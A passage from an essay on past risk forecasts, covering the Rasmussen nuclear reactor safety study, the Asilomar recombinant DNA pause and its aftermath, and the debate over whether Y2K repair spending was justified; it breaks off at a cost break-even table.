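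The industry was more confident than the data allowed. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, argued from operating experience that the core-melt estimate "cannot be an underestimation". It also said the figure could not be too low by more than a factor of four. An industry report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, gave the same limit and described the study as most likely too pessimistic. A rate of one in 7,000 is within a factor of four of the estimate, so that limit may yet prove right, but the claim that the estimate could not be too low now looks wrong, or at least premature.

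Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years are about 3.3 times as probable if the true rate is one in 7,000 as if it is Rasmussen's one in 20,000, which is modest evidence against his estimate. The same record rules out the older belief in one meltdown per million reactor-years, because the chance of three or more would then be less than two in a million. Rasmussen's study was probably too optimistic, but it was far closer to the truth than the belief it replaced.

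The study was less accurate about cost. Rasmussen's team estimated the largest possible damage outside a plant at $14 billion, or about $64 billion in 2017 prices, and put the chance of it at one in a billion per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the worst accidents have cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Their totals include the wrecked plants and replacement electricity, which the study left out, but this explains only part of the gap.

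### How the nuclear agencies treated dissent

In January 1972 the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opened hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work. Opponents accused it of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Several engineers from the AEC's own laboratories also expressed doubts under questioning. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973, so the dissenters had some effect.

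Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, also worried about safety. In his memoirs, he recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was concerned about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, calculated that if every American received the full dose of radiation that federal guidelines allowed, it would cause 16,000 extra cases of cancer a year, a figure they later doubled. Tamplin then lost most of his staff. He considered this a reprisal, which the laboratory denied. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the danger, but they were right that the limit was too high. The AEC was also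 right that people near reactors received only a tiny fraction of that dose.

Dissent did not always end a career, and Hanauer remained an adviser after bluntly criticising the manufacturers' numbers. In May 1975 he wrote in an internal memo that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything" (quoted in Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*).

About 90 people and organisations from outside the team sent in some 1,800 pages of comments on Rasmussen's draft. The team judged that most of the comments needed no response. Lewis and colleagues found that the team had ignored or evaded some good objections, and that part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality". They also blamed some of the critics, whose weak comments made the serious ones harder to find.

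### The danger of exaggerating the danger

People can also overestimate the harm from nuclear power. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. They put gas at about 3 and nuclear power at less than 0.1.

Meltdowns have probably been more common than Rasmussen's team estimated, but nuclear power has still killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl. The World Health Organization has projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from the accident. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, it would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour.

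Fear of radiation can also do harm. After the Fukushima accident, more than 150,000 people left their homes, including frail patients whom rescuers moved in haste. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. Neighbouring Miyagi recorded fewer than 1,000 such deaths, although the tsunami killed several times as many people there as in Fukushima. The difference suggests that the evacuation and the years of displacement that followed caused many deaths.

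By contrast, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to their radiation doses. That does not show that everyone should have stayed, because nobody knew in the first days how much radiation would escape, and the evacuation reduced the doses. But a slower and better-prepared evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes would probably have saved lives.

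### Signs visible in 1975

From the day of publication, anyone who read both the main report and the summary could see how much doubt the summary left out. The NRC then repeated the comparisons in its press release with even fewer caveats.

The sponsor's interest was also public. In September 1973, two years before the study was finished, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. An AEC official's notebook later revealed that the agency's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740, and that one commissioner opposed the study if it showed the loss of even one life.

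However, the sponsor's interest did not predict the result. The AEC wanted reassurance but got a meltdown rate about 50 times the figure it had in mind. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, offers better evidence that interests affect such estimates. For ten serious safety violations since 2000, he found that the companies' risk estimates averaged about 13% of the NRC's. Some of that gap may come from how he chose the cases, because a violation counts as serious only if the NRC's estimate is high.

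The study used many sources of data, but its main estimate came from one method applied to two plants. To its credit, the team invited criticism and published its methods in great detail. But Lewis and colleagues later found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly.

Above all, nobody could test the estimate, because American plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years, all without a meltdown. The chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time was 99% if the true rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 90% if the rate was ten times higher.

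## Recombinant DNA: the hazards feared at Asilomar

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own recombinant DNA experiments because they feared the experiments might create new diseases. Nobody had seen this happen, but the biologists could test much of the danger on mice and volunteers, whereas nuclear engineers had to wait decades for enough accidents to test their estimates. Within about five years, most of the biologists had come to believe that ordinary experiments of this kind were safe. The fear was largely unfounded, though it is much less clear that the precautions were a mistake.

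### What biologists feared

In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces of DNA with matching ends will join, whatever species they come from. A biologist can therefore insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries outside its main chromosome. The bacterium copies the plasmid each time it divides. If it divides every half hour, it will have about a billion descendants after 15 hours, and nearly all of them will carry the gene.

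Most laboratories used a strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Its wild relatives live in the human gut. Biologists worried that a modified strain might escape, settle in people and produce a toxin such as the one that causes botulism. They also feared it might pass antibiotic resistance to bacteria that cause disease, or carry genes from a tumour virus and give people cancer.

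The first fear was about tumour viruses. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the several million people who received it had shown no obvious change in cancer rates, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). But cancer can take decades to develop, and nobody had yet done a full study.

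### The pause of 1974

Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety rules.

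The committee admitted that it had few data and was judging potential risks. Berg later told Katja Grace, who studied the episode as a possible model for AI safety, that the committee's members thought there was probably little or no danger, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that, as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause.

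Some biologists thought the committee had gone too far. Bernard Davis of Harvard argued in September 1974 that gut bacteria must already pick up foreign DNA, and that if the resulting combinations had an advantage, they would already be common. This argument was good for ordinary genes but weaker for combinations that might never have occurred in nature.

### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with sixteen journalists watching. A panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate system of restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that its recommendations would become law. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end the pause without adopting the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him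 what had changed in six months.

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked panel members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. The panel admitted that it had too little experience. Most of the scientists at the meeting were molecular biologists, and few were specialists in public health. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later noted that no ecologists were there. Anderson and his colleague William Smith presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the discussion moved too fast for people to absorb such findings.

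Others wanted more caution. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wrote a minority report on his own, asking colleagues not to insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria until safer bacteria were available. His panel moved towards his position the next day. An activist group called Science for the People asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say, in a letter that the meeting did not formally discuss.

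On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement. They had not planned a vote, because they expected to lose, but participants insisted. Only four or five people opposed the final text, including Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method with Boyer. Cohen objected to approving a statement before he had seen its final wording.

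### Matching the precautions to the risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. It describes the levels below, each of which includes the precautions of the one listed before it.

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
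| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria | Inserting random pieces of mammalian DNA |
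| High | Airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust, rigorously tested bacteria | Adding genes that could make a very dangerous microbe resistant to antibiotics |
| Deferred | None thought adequate | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes |

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to design bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. This was the main new idea at Asilomar, and he called it biological containment. It would still work if somebody spilled a flask or broke a rule.

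The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which broadly followed the Asilomar levels, and three levels for the bacteria themselves. EK1 meant ordinary K-12. EK2 meant a strain so weak that no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so even at EK2 about ten might survive if a millilitre spilled.

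Biologists could trade one kind of containment for the other. To insert random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, they needed either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2. The rules applied only to laboratories that took NIH money, but companies generally followed them too.

### How the estimate of danger fell

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, including many specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. To start an epidemic, it would have to survive in the gut, make something harmful there and spread to other people. K-12 usually didn't survive in the gut for long. Most volunteers who swallowed billions of the bacteria stopped excreting them within about a week. Researchers had also added genes that help other bacteria cause disease, but these had not made K-12 dangerous.

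The participants agreed that adding foreign DNA would not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, writes that biologists stopped treating this as a serious hazard after that. Some participants thought it was still an open question whether K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier bacteria.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had strongly supported the pause and then built the first EK2 strain, which could not grow without chemicals that are scarce in the gut. Researchers could not establish it even in germ-free rats and mice, which have no other gut bacteria to compete with it. He came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules on them, according to the National Library of Medicine's note on a letter by Curtiss (1977).

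Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Infected mice make antibodies, so even a mild infection would show up in a blood test. In a laboratory with the strictest containment, they inserted the virus's DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and fed or injected the bacteria into mice. None of the mice given live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA became infected with polyoma.

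They also gave animals the viral DNA without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) report in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. The typical infective dose was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. A bacterium that released viral DNA in the gut would therefore be a very poor way to spread the disease.

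The results were only partly reassuring. Purified plasmid DNA could infect mice when injected if it carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* in 1979 that this showed the hazard was real. They were right that viral DNA could still cause infection after growing in bacteria, but it did so far less efficiently than the ordinary virus, which biologists already handled. A stronger objection is that the experiments tested only one virus and gave no evidence about toxins or antibiotic resistance.

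The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and lowered the precautions for most E. coli K-12 work again in 1980. One member of its advisory committee objected that weakened strains had survived in people longer than expected, and that nobody had properly tested whether they could pass genes to the most common gut bacteria. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions or were exempt from the guidelines.

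Historians disagree about how far the evidence explains this change. *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) emphasises the politics of risk assessment and the scientific uncertainty that remained when the controls were relaxed. Scientists wanted to stop Congress from passing restrictive laws, and companies wanted to use the technique. But the later record supports the scientists' conclusion about K-12, even if some of them reached it because it suited them.

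### Did the rules prevent a disaster?

The early safety record could not show whether the rules were working. By about 1978, researchers had completed more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Even if each study had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of no harm in 250 studies would have been about 78% (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Researchers had also done many of these studies under strict precautions.

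Later experience is much better evidence. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years with no documented harm to public health. Most of them took place after the NIH relaxed its rules. If strict containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have appeared once laboratories stopped using it.

The precautions were also weaker than people believed. Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had recently retested the idea behind some of the disabled strains and found that the bacteria could live on nutrients that spilled out when wild *E. coli* broke open nearby. Biologists also learned that bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, as Davis had argued. Ordinary experiments with K-12 probably posed almost no hazard.

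That conclusion does not extend to every experiment deferred in 1975. Laboratories still use strict containment for work on dangerous microbes, so the clean record for that work may partly reflect the precautions. Church gave the example of researchers who unexpectedly made mousepox virus deadlier to mice by adding an immune-system gene. Small harms may also have gone unnoticed, because laboratories did not systematically check their staff for infection.

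### Was the precaution reasonable?

Berg later accepted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he still thought it "sensible to choose the prudent approach" when data were lacking. Grace tentatively agrees, because she found no strong argument for safety that scientists should have seen in advance. Her judgement seems a little too generous, since Davis had made his argument in 1974 and Anderson and Smith presented their results at the meeting. However, their evidence did not cover tumour viruses, so it could not have settled whether the research was safe.

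A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution only if the precaution itself does little enough harm. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, strict rules would prevent half of those deaths, and the resulting delay to medical research would lead to 1,000 deaths. On average, the rules would save lives only if the chance of disaster was above 1 in 500 (1,000 ÷ 500,000).

Testing can greatly reduce the harm caused by caution. Suppose a reliable test would take a twentieth as long, and the delay would lead to 50 deaths. Scientists could pause for the test and keep the rules only if it showed that the danger was real. That would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above about 1 in 10,000. A pause is therefore easiest to defend when people use it to find out whether they need a longer one.

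By this standard, the pause of 1974 looks reasonable. It lasted seven months, applied to a few kinds of experiment and led to a plan for reducing the risk. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend, because they lasted almost four years and the polyoma results did not appear until 1979. The Asilomar statement had given high priority to research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside and whether their DNA could infect animals. With faster testing, the NIH could probably have relaxed the rules sooner.

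Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the delay did. Watson recalled waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted. Berg and Singer (1995) explain in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the first medical products would have taken time anyway, because the methods proved harder to use than scientists had expected. Human insulin made by bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980, and most patients already had insulin from animals. The delay therefore probably caused few early deaths, although slower basic research may have held back later treatments.

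Berg and Church both told Grace that Asilomar also improved laboratory safety, which would have helped with natural diseases whether or not the feared hazard was real. Many biochemists at the time had little training in handling microbes. They sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth and poured them down the sink.

It is less certain that the rules would have stopped a real catastrophe. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month and could destroy civilisation. Halving the chance of escape would delay the disaster by only about a month. Containment that only makes escape less likely works best against hazards that people can survive and learn from.

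### What the organisers left off the agenda

David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. He later said the scientists did not feel qualified to settle moral questions for everyone else. He and Berg told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

The exclusion of weapons is the hardest to defend. The meeting's own panel on plasmids had written that military uses might pose the greatest danger, and it wanted a treaty to ban them. Soviet weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA methods to engineer microbes, which became known after the Soviet Union collapsed. Church thinks people at Asilomar should have worried about deliberate misuse. But safety rules for American laboratories could not have stopped a secret Soviet programme, and an international treaty against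 biological weapons already existed. Baltimore believes natural microbes are still more promising as weapons than engineered ones.

Commercial use of recombinant DNA was closer than the Asilomar agenda implied. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about the plan. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025) concludes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that commercial interests increasingly shaped how scientists used the technology. In the race to produce insulin, a team at Boyer's university broke the NIH rules by using a plasmid before the agency had certified it.

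Berg defends the narrow agenda by arguing that the other issues were still far off in 1975. That was a fair description of altering human embryos, but not of patents. Still, the meeting's three and a half days were barely enough to agree on laboratory safety. Nobody organised a comparable effort on the subjects left out, which was a more serious failure than the narrow agenda.

### The anniversary and mirror-image bacteria

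About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025, and this time the programme included biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. The meeting produced separate appeals instead of a single set of rules. This is unsurprising, since the participants had much wider interests than the molecular biologists of 1975 and no single experiment to decide about.

They also discussed mirror-image bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things can take two forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody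 create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

As in 1974, some of the people who gave the warning had worked towards the technology they now feared. But they gave it much earlier in the technology's development, when they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They also included immunologists and ecologists, whose fields had few representatives at Asilomar.

The danger of mirror bacteria is also much harder to test. Biologists could feed K-12 to volunteers because they had worked with this weak strain for decades, but they cannot release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. They can safely test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, though a reassuring result would not rule out many other ways the organism could cause harm.

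The case for restraint therefore depends more on how little useful research it would prevent. Chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without creating a living cell. Some researchers worry that a broad ban would stop this work too. A ban only on mirror-image organisms would block much less research than the restrictions of 1975, which covered a technique that much of biology was about to adopt.

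### Who could have seen the error in 1975?

When Anderson asked for a show of hands, anyone in the hall could see that the panel was too narrow. The missing specialists would probably have lowered the estimate of danger. The Falmouth meeting, where experts in infectious disease had a larger role, was much more reassuring.

The risk estimates were also vague. The statement sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk without giving probabilities, and it called the estimates "difficult and intuitive". Janet Mertz, the student who had planned the SV40 experiment with Berg, said she would not accept even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of creating something dangerous. Watson wrote in 1979 that he would not spend a penny to find out whether such diseases existed. No measurement could have resolved a disagreement that wide. There was little direct evidence, so people mostly argued from imagined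 scenarios.

As a group, the scientists overestimated the hazard. An observer who looked for conflicts of interest would have expected them to play it down, because they wanted to continue their research. Berg noticed that they readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Some, however, also wanted to avoid outside regulation, which gave them a reason to accept strict rules of their own.

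Dissenters faced some pressure. Cohen said people with contrary views had been afraid to speak, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. But the pressure was hard to see from outside, because Watson and Lederberg objected openly and kept their standing.

The written statement said that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than suspected, and it called for regular reassessment. The public missed some of these caveats. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research for several months, even though the new NIH guidelines were already in force.

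## The year 2000 computer problem

The fault behind the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) was real, and programmers could demonstrate it by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing it. When 1 January 2000 passed with little trouble, some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that there had never been much to repair. The evidence suggests that large organisations had real faults to fix, but that much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary.

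### How two-digit years go wrong

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by leaving out the century and storing 1965 as 65. Few of them expected their programs to last until 2000.

Suppose a pension program works out the age of a woman born in 1930 using only the last two digits of each year. In 1999 it correctly calculates 99 − 30 = 69. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 30 = −30. Depending on how the programmer wrote it, the program might stop, reject her claim, or ignore the minus sign and treat her as 30. Programs that compare dates can also go wrong. Because 00 is less than 99, a bank card due to expire in 2000 can look as if it expired in 1900.

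In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's work on the problem, describes the main repairs. The more thorough one was to store all four digits of the year, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1930 = 70. But programmers then had to change every file and program that exchanged dates with the one they were repairing.

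The cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would get the woman's age right, but it would treat a man born in 1915 as born in 2015. Connected systems also had to use the same cut-off, and the rule in this example would fail in 2020.

Many devices, such as lifts and factory controllers, contain small built-in computers called embedded systems. Owners often could not reprogram these computers and had to replace any that were faulty.

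### Three different claims

People often failed to distinguish three claims: that the faults existed, that they would cause many small failures, and that failures would spread until power, banking or supplies broke down.

Hardly anyone disputed that the faults existed. In 1992, a Minnesota school system invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds because its records gave her year of birth only as 88.

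By late 1999, official forecasters expected many small failures and little lasting harm. In a November report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), the US Department of Commerce predicted no more than a "transient effect" on economic growth. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked under the United Nations, expected many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, according to E-Commerce Times.

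Fear of linked failures was stronger in 1997 and 1998. Power companies need telephone lines, telephone exchanges need electricity, and banks need both, so a failure in one might disable the others. In 1997 the economist Ed Yardeni warned a Senate committee of severe economic damage. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's committee on the problem, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In January 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that 15% of American companies and half of Japanese ones would suffer a "mission-critical failure".

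Ross Anderson, who taught computer security at Cambridge University, gave unusually precise estimates in July 1998. He put the chance of serious disruption across Britain at 5%, lesser disruption in some regions at 15%, and harm mainly through business failures abroad at 60%. That left a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes these views as fairly typical of the engineers working on the problem.

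These engineers were worried, but they did not agree that a catastrophe was coming. The actual outcome was close to one that Anderson had given a 20% chance, so it does little to discredit his forecast. His estimates also accounted for the repairs already under way, so they do not show what he would have expected if everyone had done nothing.

### What it cost and what failed

Brown and Campbell put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The federal government accounted for about $8.5 billion of this. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists other estimates ranging from $134 billion to $225 billion.

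Estimates of the worldwide cost are even less certain. The research firm IDC estimated $297 billion for 1995 to 2001, while its competitor Gartner had earlier predicted $300 billion to $600 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Some organisations estimated their costs simply by multiplying their lines of code by a standard price, often a dollar a line.

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported failures, none of which caused serious disruption. A bank fault delayed by one day $50 million of payments under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Some British birth certificates gave the year as 1900. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if he or she had rented a film for 100 years.

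Some repairs caused new failures. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours, according to *A Tale of Two Thousands* (2000), a column in a computing journal.

The worst known failure in Britain was in a program that nine hospitals used to assess pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

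### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspapers before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. He later concluded in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that most of the spending was wasted. He accepted that organisations needed to repair a few critical systems in advance. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means correcting faults after they appear, as people do with most software.

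Quiggin's main evidence is that those who prepared little fared about as well as those who prepared a lot. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999. That November a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Neither Italy nor eastern Europe, which had prepared even less, suffered serious failures. Small firms and schools that had made no preparations also reopened in January with few problems.

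He also argues that people could have foreseen this in early 1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, and accounting programs were already handling dates in 2000. In a draft of the same article, Quiggin (2004) reported Gartner's estimate that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, he reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

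The absence of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against a forecast of hundreds, but weaker evidence against a forecast of a handful. If the expected number that year was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Gartner's percentages would then imply another five or six expected from January 2000 onwards. Many of the accounting systems had also been repaired before they first had to process a date in 2000.

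The evidence from 1999 also came too late to save most of the money. Americans spent about $30 billion of the $100 billion total that year. If they had all switched on 1 January 1999 to fixing faults as they appeared, they could have saved at most about 30% of the total. To show that most of the spending was avoidable, Quiggin needs evidence that was available by 1997 or 1998.

### What defenders of the repairs say

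Defenders of the spending argue that early repairs also protected people who did nothing. When a manufacturer corrected its software for a cautious customer, it could send the same correction to its other customers. Programmers also developed tools that found faulty dates automatically. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually a few cents, so countries that started late could catch up cheaply.

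Quiggin replies that if this is true, Australia should have waited and copied Italy. That is a good argument for any one country, but not every country could have waited for somebody else to develop the tools. His reply about embedded systems is stronger. Officials had said that each organisation needed to check its own devices one by one, and a foreign company's checks could not have covered the devices in an Italian factory.

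Another defence is that less computerised countries had less to lose. This is plausible for much of eastern Europe, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. Italy did spend money on the problem, however. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of its dependence on technology. Italy spent about $97 per line, half as much as the United States ($195), while Venezuela spent $38. The gap between Italy and the United States was probably wider over the whole decade, because Americans had started earlier.

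Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, added that large companies treated the problem as global and repaired their systems wherever they operated. Even so, he wrote in *Y2K aftermath* that he found it hard to believe every organisation had finished on time and missed nothing important. He conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much.

The best direct evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and no one could get in or out. Tests also showed that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. According to Smith, in *Y2K*, Peter de Jager, a consultant whose 1993 article had helped publicise the problem, said companies spent the money because they had tried dates in 2000 and "the systems stopped working".

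Such stories show that some faults were serious, but not that they were common. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates in some way. Of those, 4% had a problem, or about three controllers in total. Kraft still had reason to find them, because a faulty controller could undercook food.

Embedded systems in general were far safer than experts had expected. In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual forecast was that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001% would. A British government report had estimated that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in the world. For that many systems, the forecast implied at least 140 million failures and the later tests implied about 70,000.

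At the end of 1996, an aluminium smelter shut down because its software could not handle the 366th day of the year. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production. Date faults could therefore do physical harm, though this one did not spread beyond the plant. The incident also contradicted one of Quiggin's reasons for doubting the danger, which was that earlier leap years had caused no publicised trouble.

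### Which comparison would settle it

Comparing countries cannot settle the argument, because they differed in how much they relied on computers and how many corrections they received from abroad. A better comparison would be between organisations in the same country that did the same work with similar equipment but spent very different amounts.

Anderson found that his local water company was spending about £30 million on the problem, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. He doubted that their systems differed enough to justify the gap. The Senate committee's list of British failures doesn't include a water company, which slightly supports Quiggin's view. But the list is incomplete, and the northern company may have spent more later or used corrections that others had paid for.

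The crucial question is what happened to faulty systems that neither the owner nor the supplier corrected. Quiggin's view would mean that they mostly kept working or were cheap to fix, while his critics' view would mean that many failed badly. Answering the question would require a list of each organisation's systems, the corrections it installed, and the cost of every failure.

Nobody seems to have collected these data. Organisations had no reason to publicise faults that they could quietly fix. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Quiggin complained in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that there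 was still no serious evaluation and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The evidence about small firms is clearer. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. Small failures were fairly common, as forecasters had said, but most firms coped with them easily. A problem such as a wrong date on an invoice could be fixed after it appeared.

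Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works much less well for faults that nobody notices. The Down's syndrome program kept running and produced believable results, so the hospitals did not know they had anything to fix. Waiting is also a poor policy for a bank whose accounts might take weeks to reconstruct. Quiggin's argument is therefore strong for most small firms and simple devices, but weaker for large systems that depend on dates.

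Other guesses about how much money was wasted vary widely. IDC estimated that hype had caused $70 billion of unnecessary spending worldwide (Barton, *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*), a little under a quarter of its estimate of total spending. The technology writer Robert X. Cringely guessed that about half the money was wasted. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations, told Slate in 2009 that 80% to 90% of it was well spent.

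### How large a risk would have justified the cost?

The table shows how much the repairs had to reduce the probability of losses of different sizes to be worth $100 billion. It uses a break-even calculation like the one for the swine flu vaccine. The American economy produced about $9.6 trillion in 1999, so a loss of $1 trillion would have been roughly a tenth of a year's output. The last column repeats the calculation for the $30 billion that Americans spent in 1999.

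| Loss if the repairs were not made | Reduction in probability needed to justify $100 billion | Reduction needed to justify $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100 percentage points | 30 points |
| $500 billion | 20 points | 6 points |
| $1 trillion | 10 points | 3 points |
| $2 trillion | 5 points | 1.5 points |

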